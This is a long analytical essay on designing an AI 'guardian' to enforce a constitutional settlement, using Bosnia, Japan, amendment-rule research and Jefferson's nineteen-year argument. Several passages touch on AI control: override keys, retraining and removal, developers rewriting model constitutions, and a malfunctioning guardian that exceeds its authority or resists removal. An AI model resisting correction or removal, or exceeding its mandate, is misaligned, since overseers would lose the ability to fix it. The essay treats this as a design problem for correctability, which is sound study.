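The High Representative's recent conflict with Republika Srpska, the Serb-led part of Bosnia, shows how far an outside enforcer may have to go. Christian Schmidt, a German politician, took the post in 2021 without the UN Security Council's approval. Republika Srpska, Russia and China never recognised him, according to a TASS report carried in Mondo's *Minić*.

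ATV's *Demokratija, suverenitet i vladavina prava moraju biti vraćeni BiH* gives the Republika Srpska government's account of what followed, which is that of one side in the dispute:

1. Schmidt decreed that it was a crime to disobey the High Representative's decisions.
2. Prosecutors charged Milorad Dodik, then president of Republika Srpska, for putting into force laws that its own assembly had passed.
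3. After the verdict, the election commission used another rule that Schmidt had imposed to strip Dodik of his office.
4. Republika Srpska had to hold an early election.

The government argues that all this was unlawful because Bosnia's constitution requires the legislature to adopt every law. Accepting that argument would have forced the High Representative to rely on the consent of the politicians he was trying to restrain, but rejecting it exposed him to the charge that he was breaking the constitution to save it. An AI guardian would face the same problem if the settlement it enforced didn't clearly define the guardian's powers.

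Dodik lost his office but still leads his party. In October 2026 he called on the Security Council to annul the decisions that High Representatives had imposed without parliamentary approval, N1's *OHR upozorio UN na opasnost od odcjepljenja RS-a* reports. That same month, the High Representative's office told the council that politicians were blocking laws by denying parliament a quorum and were not carrying out Constitutional Court decisions. It warned that Republika Srpska was setting up parallel institutions that could lead to gradual separation in practice.

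Republika Srpska's assembly demanded that the Constitutional Court's foreign judges leave, according to N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms*. Republika Srpska had also failed to fill vacant seats on the court. Mondo's *Krišok poručio* reports that in December the acting High Representative, Louis Crishock, called on Republika Srpska to appoint the missing judges and said that only a constitutional amendment could change how judges are chosen.

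These are mostly failures to act, and they are harder to deal with than a coup. A guarantor can stop soldiers from occupying parliament, but if legislators stay away, it has to force them to attend, do their work for them or leave it undone. A constitution needs people to pass budgets, appoint judges and form governments. An AI guardian strong enough to prevent every coup would still face this problem, and if it did the work itself, it would gradually become the government.

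### Disagreement among Bosnia's guarantors

The High Representative's foreign backers were also becoming less united. ATV reported that an American diplomat told the Security Council in May 2026 that the office was never meant to be permanent. Schmidt had announced his resignation two days earlier, under pressure from the Trump administration, according to N1. Dnevnik.ba's *Europa i Amerika žele zatvaranje OHR-a* (2026) reports that the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, confirmed in July that the EU also wanted the office to close.

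They still could not agree on who should run it in the meantime. Crishock, an American diplomat and Schmidt's deputy, took over as acting High Representative on 1 July. The Steering Board set 14 July as the deadline for choosing a permanent successor. European members rejected the Italian candidate proposed by the United States and Italy, and Washington did not support the French candidate France and Germany wanted. The board still had no successor when it met in December, according to Mondo's *Počinje dvodnevno zasjedanje PIC-a u Sarajevu*.

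The conditions for closing the High Representative's office are another source of deadlock. Before it closes, Bosnia is supposed to meet a list of objectives and conditions known as "5+2". RTV Slon's *Uoči sjednice UN-a* (2026) reports that the office saw no progress on them, while Republika Srpska's government rejected the list as illegitimate. That government wants the office closed immediately and the laws imposed by High Representatives annulled. The guarantors may have to stay indefinitely if they insist on the conditions, but if they drop them, Republika Srpska's leaders will learn that they can outlast the guarantors by refusing to cooperate.

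An AI guardian might never lose interest in this way, but its makers' disagreements could still affect it. If several countries had to approve its updates or choose its supervisors, a dispute between them could leave it without a clear authority, as happened with Bosnia's guarantors in 2026. A guardian that needed no one's approval would avoid this problem, but no one could correct it.

### Who defended Japan's constitution

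Japan's 1946 constitution is the best-known success among those written under occupation. General Douglas MacArthur, who led the American occupation, gave his staff a week to draft it. The occupation ended in 1952, and in 2008 the constitution was still in force and had never been amended.

Elkins and colleagues argue that Japan's postwar constitution survived because it became self-enforcing, a process that began during drafting. The Japanese government first produced a cautious revision of the 1889 Meiji constitution that left sovereignty with the emperor. After the revision leaked to the press in February 1946, MacArthur's staff took over and presented their own draft, in English. Japanese negotiators still won some changes, including a second chamber of parliament and the removal of an article that would have made the state the ultimate owner of all land.

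Both sides had reasons to hide how much the Americans had written. MacArthur wanted the other Allies, some of whom wanted to punish the emperor, to think that the matter was out of his hands. The Japanese government wanted to avoid the embarrassment of a foreign constitution. The final version was in everyday Japanese, unlike the archaic Meiji text, so ordinary citizens could more easily tell when the government broke it. Its rights also looked familiar. When the researchers compared them with those in the 63 constitutions then in force, the Meiji constitution was the closest match.

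(Japan adopted the new text by following the Meiji constitution's own procedure for revision. Under the researchers' usual rule, that would make it an amendment, but they count it as a new constitution.)

The settlement also gave each side something to protect. The right wanted to keep the emperor, and the left wanted to keep Article 9, which renounces war and armed forces. Neither side got everything it wanted, but if they had united to reject the draft, the other Allies might have imposed a harsher one.

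Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, which governed almost continuously from 1955, wanted to revise the constitution but could never get the required two-thirds of parliament. The Socialists consistently held enough seats to block it. In the 2007 model, constitutions last longer when they are easier to amend, but Japan's demanding amendment rule helped protect its constitution because a large, organised minority wanted to use the rule.

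In 1960, Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi pushed a new security treaty with the United States through parliament in a secret session while the opposition was absent. The treaty gave Japan a larger role in its own defence. Thousands of people protested, and Kishi eventually resigned. Elkins and colleagues see this as citizens punishing a breach of the constitution's procedures, eight years after the Americans stopped governing Japan.

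The treaty survived, however, and amounted to an informal reinterpretation of Article 9. An AI guardian ordered to enforce the article's original meaning might have blocked the treaty. That would have kept Japan closer to the text but also strengthened the conservatives' case for replacing it.

American power may have continued to help Japan's constitution survive after 1952. In their essay on military occupations, Elkins and colleagues suggest that US military protection may have indirectly preserved it, since a country with a powerful ally has less need for a large army of its own. Japan is therefore an imperfect test of what happens when an outside enforcer leaves.

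By 2008 domestic opposition to revising the constitution was weakening too. The Socialists had collapsed, and the new main opposition party, which included former Liberal Democrats, did not oppose revision. Elkins and colleagues expected some change within a few years, though they thought most of the text would remain. Their account suggests that a constitution can lose even strong defenders when the party system changes.

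Iraq's 2005 constitution offered its potential losers much less. The drafters postponed dividing oil revenue until after an election that the Shia were sure to win, which gave the Sunni little reason to support the settlement. An outside enforcer could have made the Sunni obey it, but that would not have given them a reason to defend it later.

### How an AI guardian would differ

The outside guarantors differed greatly in power. MacArthur could overrule the Japanese government, and the Soviet Union had troops in Hungary and Poland. The High Representative can issue decrees, but needs Bosnian prosecutors, courts and election officials to apply them. The European Union has a military force in Bosnia, but the Security Council must renew its mandate every year. An AI guardian that controlled the army and police would be more like MacArthur than the High Representative.

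None of these guarantors was impartial. Elkins and colleagues point out that Haiti's 1918 constitution, written under American occupation, made it easier for foreigners to own land, which suited American investors. They also describe Iraq's rules for approving treaties as favourable to oil agreements with the United States. An AI guardian may have no stake in land or oil, but its makers might, and they could write rules in their own favour before it began work. The guardian would then enforce those rules even if it were impartial itself.

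A foreign government also has to justify staying to its own voters and allies. The political difficulties in Bosnia include years of argument with Russia and, in 2026, a dispute between the United States and its European partners. An AI guardian's running costs might be low by comparison, but if it depended on a foreign company or government for chips, repairs or updates, that supplier could still decide to stop providing them.

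The most important difference between foreign guarantors and an AI guardian is how likely they are to leave. Foreign guarantors leave when their interests or governments change, so a politician who opposes the settlement can wait for them to go. An AI guardian that was certain to stay would remove this reason to wait. But in the historical cases, the prospect of departure also gave people a reason to prepare for it. They would not have that reason if they expected the guardian to stay, and its protection would then end only if it failed, probably without warning.

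### Whether people lose the habit of enforcement

Elkins and colleagues expect outside enforcement to weaken a country's own defences, because citizens who leave breaches to a foreign power get no practice in resisting them. If this is right, constitutions should fail sooner after longer occupations, once the occupier has left. The lifespans in *Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul* allow a rough check. Of the 42 constitutions, 26 have a recorded lifespan after the occupier left. The median was seven years where the occupation had lasted seven years or less, and three years where it had lasted longer.

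This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. Only nine of the 26 constitutions followed a longer occupation, and one of those, Austria's 1955 constitution, had already lasted fifty years. Some dates are also doubtful. The list gives 2001 as the end of the American occupation of Afghanistan but four years as its length. Occupiers may also stay longer in countries that were less stable to begin with, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody lost any habits.

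The same difficulty arises in Bosnia, where politicians may have failed to compromise because a High Representative was there to impose solutions, or the High Representative may have stayed because they failed. After thirty-one years of outside enforcement, some of them still do not keep the bargain, but no one can observe what the same politicians would have done without that enforcement.

The possibility still matters a great deal for an AI guardian, because it might serve for much longer than any foreign power has. Suppose it keeps a settlement safe for a century and then fails. At the ordinary hazard rate, the settlement would have a 48% chance of lasting another twenty years. If the yearly hazard were instead 3.4 times as high, the ratio of a seventeen-year life expectancy to a five-year one, that chance would be about 8%.

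A designer could reduce this danger by having the guardian step in only if courts, officials and voters fail to stop a breach. People would respond first, as the Japanese public did in 1960, and so keep some practice in defending the settlement. The delay may be acceptable when a prime minister abuses parliamentary procedure, but it could let a coup succeed when soldiers are already on their way to the capital.

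## Choosing how the settlement can be changed

If an AI guardian blocked every coup and every unlawful replacement, people could change the settlement only by the means it allowed. The most striking evidence on how easy those means should be to use comes from 2007 estimates by Elkins and colleagues. A constitution one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for one that was harder to amend by the same amount.

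At a constant yearly risk, those chances correspond to about 0.7% a year for the easily amended constitution and 4.1% for the other, with median lives of 97 and 17 years. The hazard ratio of 0.05 in the regression table reflects the same effect, but it compares the two ends of the scale, which is a less realistic difference. A flexible rule doesn't make a settlement permanent, since even the easily amended constitution would have only about one chance in 1,250 of lasting 1,000 years. But the comparison suggests that forbidding change would make a settlement even less likely to last.

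### How the researchers measured ease of amendment

Elkins and colleagues estimate how easy a constitution is to amend by using the historical record to see which procedures make amendment more likely. Counting amendments would be simpler, but a turbulent decade can produce both amendments and a new constitution, so the count would reflect the turbulence as well as the rule. Reading the rule would not be enough either, because nobody can tell from the text alone whether the two successive three-fifths votes required by Brazil's 1988 constitution are harder to win than a single two-thirds vote followed by a referendum.

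1. They recorded, for each country and year, whether the country amended its constitution.
2. They estimated how the chance of an amendment depended on the procedure, including the number of actors involved, the majority required in the legislature and which bodies took part. The estimate also took account of the shocks and national characteristics in their main model.
3. They set everything except the procedure to its average and calculated the yearly chance of an amendment under each constitution's rules.

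That chance was about 18% for the first constitution in the comparison and about 1% for the second. At those rates, a country would amend the first every five or six years and the second about once a century.

This method removes much of the effect of turbulence, but it can't remove the effect of factors the researchers didn't measure. If countries whose parties cooperate well tend to choose certain procedures, the model's estimate of how much those procedures help will include some of the benefit of cooperation.

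Part of the result may also come from how the researchers count. South Korea completely overhauled its constitution more than once, but they counted it as the same constitution because the overhauls followed the existing procedure. If that procedure had been too strict to follow, they would have counted the same overhauls as ending the constitution.

It is still plausible that making a constitution hard to amend leads people to replace it. Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Alberto Fujimori in Peru could not get amendments past their legislatures, so they had their countries' constitutions replaced. In *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, the political scientist George Tsebelis describes a similar sequence, in which political actors try ordinary policy first, then amendment, and turn to replacement only when they judge amendment inadequate.

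### Does the rule matter, or the habit of amending?

Two of the three researchers, Ginsburg and Melton, later questioned whether amendment rules have much effect. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), they argued that countries differ in their "amendment culture", meaning how willing people are to amend a constitution regardless of the issue or the pressure for change. They measured it by how often a country had amended its previous constitution. That frequency predicted the amendment rate of the current constitution better than the formal rule did. Across 790 constitutions, the features of the rule had no statistically significant effect, and some of the estimated effects were the opposite of what was expected.

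Existing indexes often disagree about how hard a constitution is to amend. *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (Tsebelis 2021) reports that only three pairs of indexes had a correlation above 0.5. A finding based on one index therefore needs some caution.

Individual countries also show how weak the link can be. In the National Constitution Center's *Amendment Reform Transcript*, the legal scholar Rosalind Dixon recalls a ranking by Donald Lutz that listed Yugoslavia's constitution as the hardest to amend and the American one as the second hardest. Yugoslavia no longer exists, but the American constitution is still in force.

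The party system explains some of the variation. Mussel points out in *Consensus or Deadlock at the Last Gate* that some countries with demanding rules amend their constitutions regularly, and argues that the number of parties able to block a change depends on both the rule and the party system. The same two-thirds rule lets a party with 210 of 300 seats amend the constitution alone, but requires three parties to agree if four parties have 75 seats each.

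Ordinary laws can become just as hard to change. *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* (Merrill, 2018) describes American statutes such as the Sherman Antitrust Act as highly unamendable, although Congress can change them by its normal procedure. Political polarization has made agreement on changing them unlikely.

### The replies to Ginsburg and Melton

Tsebelis objects that a country's previous amendment rate doesn't measure culture. It partly reflects the previous rule, the party system and everything else that affected amendments at the time. Suppose one country requires a referendum under both its old and new constitutions and amends each in 4% of years, while another never requires one and amends each in 12% of years. A statistical model that includes both the rule and the old amendment rate may attribute the whole difference to the old rate, even if the referendum caused it.

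The United States shows another weakness of the measure. Americans never amended the Articles of Confederation, so by this measure their amendment culture appears "fossilized", as *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* puts it. Yet they added ten amendments to the new Constitution within three years after it took effect.

Contiades and Fotiadou agree that culture matters but deny that anyone can measure it by counting amendments. In *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016), they note that counting gives trivial and major changes equal weight and combines democracies with dictatorships. They give Greece as an example of the effect of culture. Its amendment procedure requires a general election between two parliamentary stages, so that voters can influence the result. But Greek voters usually choose a party for other reasons, and the real obstacle to amendment is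 distrust between the parties.

Tsebelis built a different index for 94 democracies. He starts from what he calls the core, the provisions that nobody can change given the amendment rule and what the decision-makers want. Suppose seven legislators each want a different voting age, from 16 to 22, and prefer ages closer to their own choice. If a change takes four votes, they can change any age except 19. If it takes five, 18, 19 and 20 are all safe, because at most four legislators want to move in the same direction from any of these ages. If it takes six, every age from 17 to 21 is safe.

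A strict rule thus protects more provisions, but provisions don't always change under a permissive one. If the voting age is already 19, for example, no majority wants to change it. Tsebelis therefore expected rigid constitutions to have consistently few important amendments, and flexible ones to have anywhere from few to many. His data supported this, and the pattern was clearer for more significant amendments. Studies that count every technical correction, or that look only for a difference in averages, can miss this pattern.

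### What remains of the case for flexibility

Ginsburg and Melton, like Tsebelis, tried to explain how often countries amend their constitutions, not how long the constitutions last. Flexibility makes a constitution last longer only if easier amendment rules lead to more amendments and those amendments reduce the pressure to replace it. Tsebelis gives good reason to believe the first condition holds for important amendments in democracies. The evidence for the second is still mainly the 2007 estimates and individual cases.

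Tsebelis leaves autocracies out of his analysis because their rulers can ignore the constitution, so an amendment rule there may have no effect. But Elkins and colleagues found that design features had similar effects in democracies and autocracies. If Tsebelis is right about autocracies, the measure of amendment ease that Elkins and colleagues used probably reflected something besides the rule.

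A very strict amendment rule seems to endanger a constitution when large majorities want important changes, and a permissive one seems to help only if people use it. The nearly sixfold difference in yearly risk between the two constitutions is best treated as an upper limit.

An AI guardian could make the formal amendment rule matter more than it has in the past. When a rule has been too strict, people have often reinterpreted it, ignored it or changed the constitution by other means, which may be one reason the formal rule predicts so little. A guardian that enforced the rule exactly would prevent this, so a mistake in the rule that a country could once have worked around would stay in force.

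### Unamendable clauses

Some drafters go beyond a strict amendment procedure and forbid amendment altogether. *Made to Be Broken*, Leviton's interview with the constitutional scholar Richard Albert, discusses an early example, the Fundamental Constitutions of Carolina. John Locke wrote them in 1669 to be permanent and unamendable, but they did not last.

Most unamendable clauses cover only certain subjects, such as human rights or the form of government. Others apply only in certain circumstances. Luxembourg's constitution barred changes to the Grand Duke's prerogatives during a regency. The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai surveyed more than 700 constitutions and found unamendable clauses in about a sixth of those written before 1945, compared with more than half of those written since 1989.

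Politicians in several countries have got round these clauses, so their popularity doesn't show that they work. Bolivia's 1828 constitution forbade any amendment for ten years, but the country replaced it in 1831. Portugal's 1976 constitution made the collective ownership of major industries an unamendable principle. When most politicians no longer wanted this, parliament removed it from the list of such principles in 1989, which allowed privatization. In Cyprus, the two communities stopped governing together despite the unamendable articles.

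Germany has had more success. Its Basic Law of 1949 forbids amendments to the principles of human dignity and federalism, and the clause is still in force. German legislators have amended other parts of the text more than sixty times, so most demands for change never conflicted with the protected principles. Those principles also had wide support, so we can't tell how well the clause would hold if a large majority turned against them.

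Courts sometimes create unamendable rules themselves. *The Constructive Unamendability of the U.S. Constitution* describes how India's Supreme Court ruled that legislators may not amend the constitution's "basic structure", although the text contains no such limit. The court decides case by case what belongs to that structure. In Colombia, the Constitutional Court lets Congress amend the constitution but not replace it with another.

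In 2019 Slovakia's Constitutional Court also struck down an amendment, because it violated principles the court considered implicit in the constitution. Parliament responded the next year by amending the constitution to take away the court's power to review amendments. A legislature can overrule a court in this way, but it could not overrule a guardian that controlled the police and army. Such a guardian would also have stopped Portugal's deletion if its makers had told it to protect the list. Past unamendable clauses were overridden fairly peacefully, partly because nobody was strong enough to enforce them.

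### Interpretation as a second way to change

A constitution can also change when a court gives the same words a new meaning. Elkins and colleagues regard this as a partial substitute for amendment, so it matters most where amendment is hard. They cite the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman's account of the United States in the 1930s, when the Supreme Court came to accept a much larger federal role in the economy without an amendment. If the court had held to its earlier reading, supporters of the New Deal would have had to get an amendment approved by three-quarters of the states or defy the court.

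The evidence that judicial review prolongs constitutional life is mixed. It had a strong effect in the 2007 model, but the effect became unclear in the later book. Contiades and Fotiadou report that Ginsburg and Melton also found signs that formal review powers may not replace amendments. A court's formal powers could matter less than its judges' willingness to update old rules.

A guardian that always consulted its original copy, as in the plan that MacAskill summarizes, could prevent this kind of change completely. If that copy made the final decision about what each clause meant, every clause would keep the meaning the founders gave it. A stored adviser with the views of the American framers might have rejected much of the New Deal, and no later generation of judges could have replaced it.

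The founders could avoid this by telling the original how to treat general words. They might tell it to read "cruel punishment" as people understand the phrase at the time of the case, but to read "two chambers" exactly as written. This works only for clauses the founders recognize as open to interpretation, and they may not know which ones will cause trouble.

Another solution is to limit the original copy to checking whether somebody had tampered with the guardian's goals and explaining what the founders meant. A court of living judges could then decide what a clause requires in the present case. But the original might not distinguish a new interpretation from a corrupted goal, because both depart from what it was trained to protect. The designer would need a rule that a published court decision counts as lawful change even when it contradicts the original's judgment.

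### Four designs for an AI-enforced settlement

The simplest design is a fixed text that nobody can change. Parties who distrust each other would know exactly what they were agreeing to, and a would-be dictator would have no amendment procedure to capture. The guardian's task would also be easier to define. But the risk of being stuck with an intolerable clause grows with the number of clauses and with time. Suppose each clause has a 1% chance per decade of becoming intolerable to most people. Over 1,000 years, a single clause has a 63% chance of becoming so, and with ten such clauses, at least one almost certainly would. The design is therefore best suited to a very short list of rules, such as a ban on certain weapons.

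A guardian could instead protect a human procedure for change, an option that Finnveden and colleagues allow for. It would make sure that votes took place, that people could vote freely and that officials counted honestly, and then enforce any result. The main danger is a ruler who wins the required majority fairly and uses it to weaken the opposition. Requiring a larger majority reduces that danger but makes necessary changes harder, and a designer can't know what the party system will look like in a century.

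Delaying a change protects the losers without giving a minority a permanent veto. Under the Greek constitution, as Tsebelis describes it, a new electoral law applies at the next election only if two-thirds of parliament supports it. Otherwise, it takes effect one election later. A government with a narrow majority can still change the system, but it can't be sure of benefiting. France, by contrast, sets its electoral system by ordinary law, and politicians switched it to proportional representation in 1985 and back in 1986.

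The third design uses tiers, with ordinary rules easy to change and the most important ones hard. Slovenia, for example, requires a two-thirds majority to change its electoral system. Germany's experience suggests that a small protected core can last if the rest of the constitution is flexible. The amendment rule has to be in the hardest tier, since otherwise a simple majority could lower the threshold and then change everything else. Portugal's parliament used a similar two-step process to remove its protected principle.

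Tiers also require somebody to decide which tier a proposal belongs in. An amendment to emergency powers may look technical but let a president postpone elections indefinitely. If the guardian classifies such proposals, it gains some of the power that India's Supreme Court has over amendments. A court could classify them instead, and the guardian could enforce the court's decision.

Under the fourth design, people can retrain the guardian to give it new goals, or remove it from power. This design can be combined with any of the others. It is the only one that deals with a guardian that has misunderstood its task or whose makers gave it the wrong one, because such a guardian might enforce even the amendment procedure incorrectly. The case for it is very strong because AI systems already have a record of exceeding their authority.

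### An override can also let in a usurper

An override that lets citizens correct a mistake could also let a president escape the settlement. Requiring several people to approve it helps, but the number must be high enough to stop the president and low enough that citizens can still use the override. Suppose nine officials from different institutions each hold a key. Each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing when the override is justified, and a 20% chance of giving in when a usurper tries to use it. The last column assumes 125 attempts in 1,000 years, the rate at which the median country is said to face violent political change.

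| Keys required | Justified override succeeds | One usurpation attempt succeeds | At least one success in 125 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | over 99.9% | 26% | almost certain |
| 5 | 99.9% | 2% | 92% |
| 7 | 95% | 0.03% | 4% |
| 9 | 39% | 0.00005% | 0.006% |

Seven keys look like a good compromise, but the figures hold only if the officials act independently. A president who controls the police can threaten all nine at once. If presidents managed this in only one attempt in 100, the chance of at least one successful usurpation in 1,000 years would be 72%, however many keys the rule required. Placing keyholders beyond a single ruler's reach therefore matters more than adding another key. Some could live abroad, though foreign keyholders would give other governments influence over the settlement.

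Retraining the guardian should require wider agreement than removing it, and a long public delay before the new goals take effect. A usurper who retrains it gets an army and a police force that will never refuse his orders, while one who removes it still has to deal with courts, soldiers and citizens, as rulers always have. Removal has to be faster, because a malfunctioning guardian could do great harm while people waited.

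If the guardian can be removed quickly, a general could have it switched off and then launch an ordinary coup. The state could reduce this risk by keeping some human forces and independent courts that are used to acting without the guardian. Even so, an override that works will let some usurpers succeed. A designer has to compare that risk with the chance that the guardian needs correcting, which is likely to be highest when it is new and untested.

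### Documents that AI developers can rewrite

AI companies already write, and often revise, texts that set out how their systems should behave. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in May 2023 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026, so a settlement permanently based on the 2023 text would have been out of date in less than three years. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, which has a similar purpose, in May 2024 and revised it several times in 2025. These texts guide commercial products and don't govern a country, but the revisions show how quickly developers change their minds about what an AI system should do.

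The political economist Andrew Hall objects that such texts don't bind the companies that write them. In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), he praises Anthropic's constitution as thoughtful but denies that it is a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it whenever it likes. The document tells Claude to resist illegitimate concentrations of power, including by Anthropic, but the company could retrain Claude to approve of whatever it did. Hall compares this to Prussia under Frederick the Great, where tolerant policies depended on the king's values and did not bind his successors. A new chief executive or owner could likewise abandon Anthropic's policies.

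The developers have good reasons to keep the texts revisable. Anthropic expects parts of its constitution to look mistaken later and intends to change it as it learns more. OpenAI also says it will keep updating the Model Spec. Training methods are imperfect, so a model could end up with harmful values without it or its makers noticing. In its constitution, Anthropic therefore puts great weight on people being able to correct Claude or shut it down. If the company gave up the power to revise Claude's instructions, it might be unable to fix its own errors.

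Hall's argument doesn't require Anthropic to give up that power. He wants amendments to go through a process that Anthropic doesn't control alone, with an outside enforcer that the company can't dismiss. The enforcer could be a court, a regulator, an independent trust, or an insurer with the right to audit. As a first step, he proposes an external board of five to seven members with access to safety evaluations and internal deliberations. The board could delay a release by 90 days while independent experts reviewed it, and an employee petition could also trigger the delay.

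He admits that no outside body yet has the technical skill to judge the most advanced models, and that a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals. His answer to the problem of competition is a promise that Anthropic would accept outside review if OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the same. A board without technical expertise might still approve whatever the company's engineers called safe, so the 90 days would help only if the board could hire people able to check the engineers' claims.

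The same objection applies more strongly to an AI guardian. If one company or ministry can retrain it alone, that organization holds final power over the settlement, whatever the amendment procedure requires. Written rules won't prevent this if the organization's engineers alone control the weights and the computers that run them. The designer would have to divide that control physically, so that no group could load a new version without the others. The guardian could then still be corrected, but its developer could not rewrite the settlement by itself.

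## Choosing how long the AI guardian's mandate should run

Amendment rules and an override let people correct an AI guardian, but somebody has to decide to use them. A mandate with an end date makes the country decide whether it still wants the guardian, even if nobody has campaigned against it.

The guardian's mandate and the constitution can last for different lengths of time. If the mandate lapses after twenty years, the constitution stays in force, and courts, officials and citizens enforce it, as they do in most countries today. A designer who wants a constitution to last for centuries can therefore still give its guardian a short mandate. The case for a longer mandate depends partly on how beneficial it is for a constitution to last.

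### What long life has bought

Elkins and colleagues think it is usually good for a constitution to last. Political parties, central banks and interest groups, which the constitution may not mention, need years under the same rules to develop. Frequent rewriting gives politicians chances to rig the rules for short-term advantage. In a country where ethnic groups compete with the state for people's loyalty, an old constitution can also become a shared symbol.

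Their data fit this view. Stable democracies tend to have durable constitutions, while stable autocracies and countries that often change regime tend to write new ones. France is one of the few countries to have stayed democratic while periodically replacing its constitution.

Foreign investment was also about four times as high in countries whose constitutions had lasted more than 17 years, although the advantage stopped growing at about 50 years. The figures seem to be total dollars, not adjusted for the size of the economy, so a few large, rich countries with old constitutions, such as the United States, could account for much of the gap.

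None of this shows causation, as the researchers acknowledge. Democracies and constitutions may break down for the same reasons, which could include the geography and history that Kyriacou and López Velásquez linked to constitutional survival.

Even if endurance causes these benefits, an AI guardian might not provide all of them. Investors want predictable rules and may not care who enforces them, but citizens might lose the habit of defending the constitution themselves. The investment advantage also levels off at about fifty years, so it is no reason to aim for 1,000.

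On the other hand, some rules outlive their use. The political scientist Robert Dahl and the legal scholar Sanford Levinson argued for a thorough review of the bargains that produced the US Constitution in 1787. One of those bargains gave every state two senators, even though California now has more than sixty times as many people as Wyoming. It helped win over the small states of 1787, but Wyoming did not join the union until 1890. Elkins and colleagues find the case for such a review plausible, although they think endurance is better for most countries.

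### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson made a more general argument against long-lasting constitutions in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. He wrote that one generation has no right to bind the next. He concluded that every constitution and every law should expire after nineteen years, and that enforcing one for longer was "an act of force, and not of right".

He calculated the number from a mortality table.

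1. He assumed that a majority of adults may bind their society, but only until most of the adults alive at the time have died.
2. He took a table by the French naturalist Buffon, which listed the ages at which 23,994 people had died.
3. He imagined a society where that many people were born every year and died at the ages in the table. It would always have 348,417 members over the age of 21.
4. He worked out that half of the adults alive on any given day would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, and rounded this up to nineteen years.

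The match between Jefferson's nineteen years and the median lifespan of constitutions is a coincidence. Jefferson's number depends on how long adults live, and that number has risen. If everyone lived to 81 and the adult population were spread evenly between 21 and 81, half of today's adults would be dead in thirty years. Meanwhile, constitutions have become shorter-lived. Neither number measures how long an AI system can be trusted with an army, so neither is a reason for a nineteen-year mandate.

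Jefferson's argument for expiry dates over repeal is more useful. He was answering the objection that a later generation can repeal any law it dislikes. He replied that repeal is difficult, because the people can't easily assemble, their representatives may not reflect their wishes, and factions take over legislatures. A law with an expiry date lapses without that effort. The argument is stronger for an AI guardian, because a malfunctioning guardian might itself resist removal, which a bad law can't do.

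Madison disagreed, replying in February 1790 that a government expiring on schedule might leave a gap before the next one, that each expiry would stir up factions, and that a constitution would never gain the respect that comes with age. Ending only the guardian's mandate avoids part of this problem because the rules stay in force, but it could still leave a gap in their enforcement.

By 1816 Jefferson had moderated his proposal. In a letter to Samuel Kercheval, he suggested giving each generation a regular opportunity to revise the constitution, which would not expire if people left it alone. Elkins and colleagues cite the letter for its mockery of people who think constitutions too sacred to touch.

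### Scheduled votes in American states

Fourteen American states require a regular vote on whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution, a rule close to Jefferson's later proposal. According to Ballotpedia's *Fourteen states require periodic votes on a constitutional convention question*, the vote comes every ten years in five states, every sixteen in Michigan and every twenty in the other eight.

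Automatic questions about holding a convention are meant to let the people act when legislators don't want change. *The Development of the Periodic State Constitutional Convention Referendum Since America’s Founding* describes three separate votes, in which people decide whether to hold a convention, elect its delegates, and approve or reject its proposals. Ballotpedia's *Mandatory vote about holding a statewide constitutional convention* quotes the political scientist John Dinan, who says automatic questions have produced more unlimited conventions of elected delegates in recent times than legislatures have. But he adds that the public is more likely to have heard a substantial debate first when legislators call the vote themselves.

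Voters last approved a state constitutional convention in 1984, in Rhode Island. That convention proposed fourteen amendments in 1986, according to Ballotpedia's *Constitutional convention referral*. Voters have rejected every proposal for a convention since then, as the law professor Quinn Yeargain explains in MSUToday's *Ask the expert* (2026).

Michigan voters most recently rejected a constitutional convention on 3 November 2026. WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026) reported that 75.6% were against it with 16% of the votes counted, and the state later certified the defeat. Support had been 23% in 1978, 28% in 1994 and 33% in 2010. The question will return to the ballot in 2042, according to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *A Brief Michigan Constitutional History* (2026).

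At today's intervals, the thirteen states other than Oklahoma would have held about 38 of these votes since 1984. If each vote had an independent 8% chance of approving a convention, the chance of 38 rejections in a row would be only about 4%, so the real chance of approval is probably lower than 8%.

The reasons for the rejections are less clear. Yeargain says that Michigan's constitution has adapted well, partly because voters can propose amendments themselves, so they may reject a convention because they don't need one. But he also cites surveys in which only a bare majority of voters knew that their state had a constitution. And because a convention can change anything, people who want one reform may vote no to protect everything else. A vote on a guardian should therefore include options between keeping it unchanged and abolishing it, such as renewing it for a shorter term.

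Younger voters may also want a review more than older ones. CBS News' *Michigan voters oppose constitutional convention by nearly 2 to 1* reports an October 2026 poll in which 26% of likely voters favoured a convention, compared with 45% of those aged 18 to 29. That would fit Jefferson's concern about binding later generations, though this is one poll and the age groups may have been small.

### How the rules of a review decide its result

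Before 1960, a constitutional convention in Michigan needed a majority of everyone who voted in the election, including people who skipped the question. Ballotpedia's *Michigan Constitutional Convention Question (1892)* records that the 1892 proposal failed even though 16,948 people voted for a convention and 16,245 voted against. A voter initiative in 1960 made the result depend only on votes cast on the question, according to CBS News' *Michigan voters to decide on state constitutional convention. Here's what that means* (2026). Voters approved a convention the next year, and it wrote the constitution that Michigan still uses.

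If a ballot question needs yes votes from a majority of everyone voting in the election, leaving it blank has the same effect as voting no. The wording of the question could therefore decide whether an AI guardian stays. Suppose 40% of voters want to end its mandate, 20% want to keep it, and 40% leave the question blank. If the question is whether to end the mandate, it fails and the guardian stays. If the question is whether to renew the mandate, it also fails, and the guardian is removed.

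A vote also has no effect unless somebody acts on it. Iowa's voters once approved a convention, but their legislature refused to call one, according to concon.info's *Periodic Constitutional Convention Comparative Information*. If voters decide to end a guardian's mandate, their decision should take effect without action by politicians, who might prefer to keep the mandate in place.

Oklahoma's constitution requires a vote at least every twenty years on whether to call a constitutional convention, but officials last put the question to voters in 1970. In 1994, 52% of voters rejected a proposal to abolish the requirement, and officials still didn't hold the vote.

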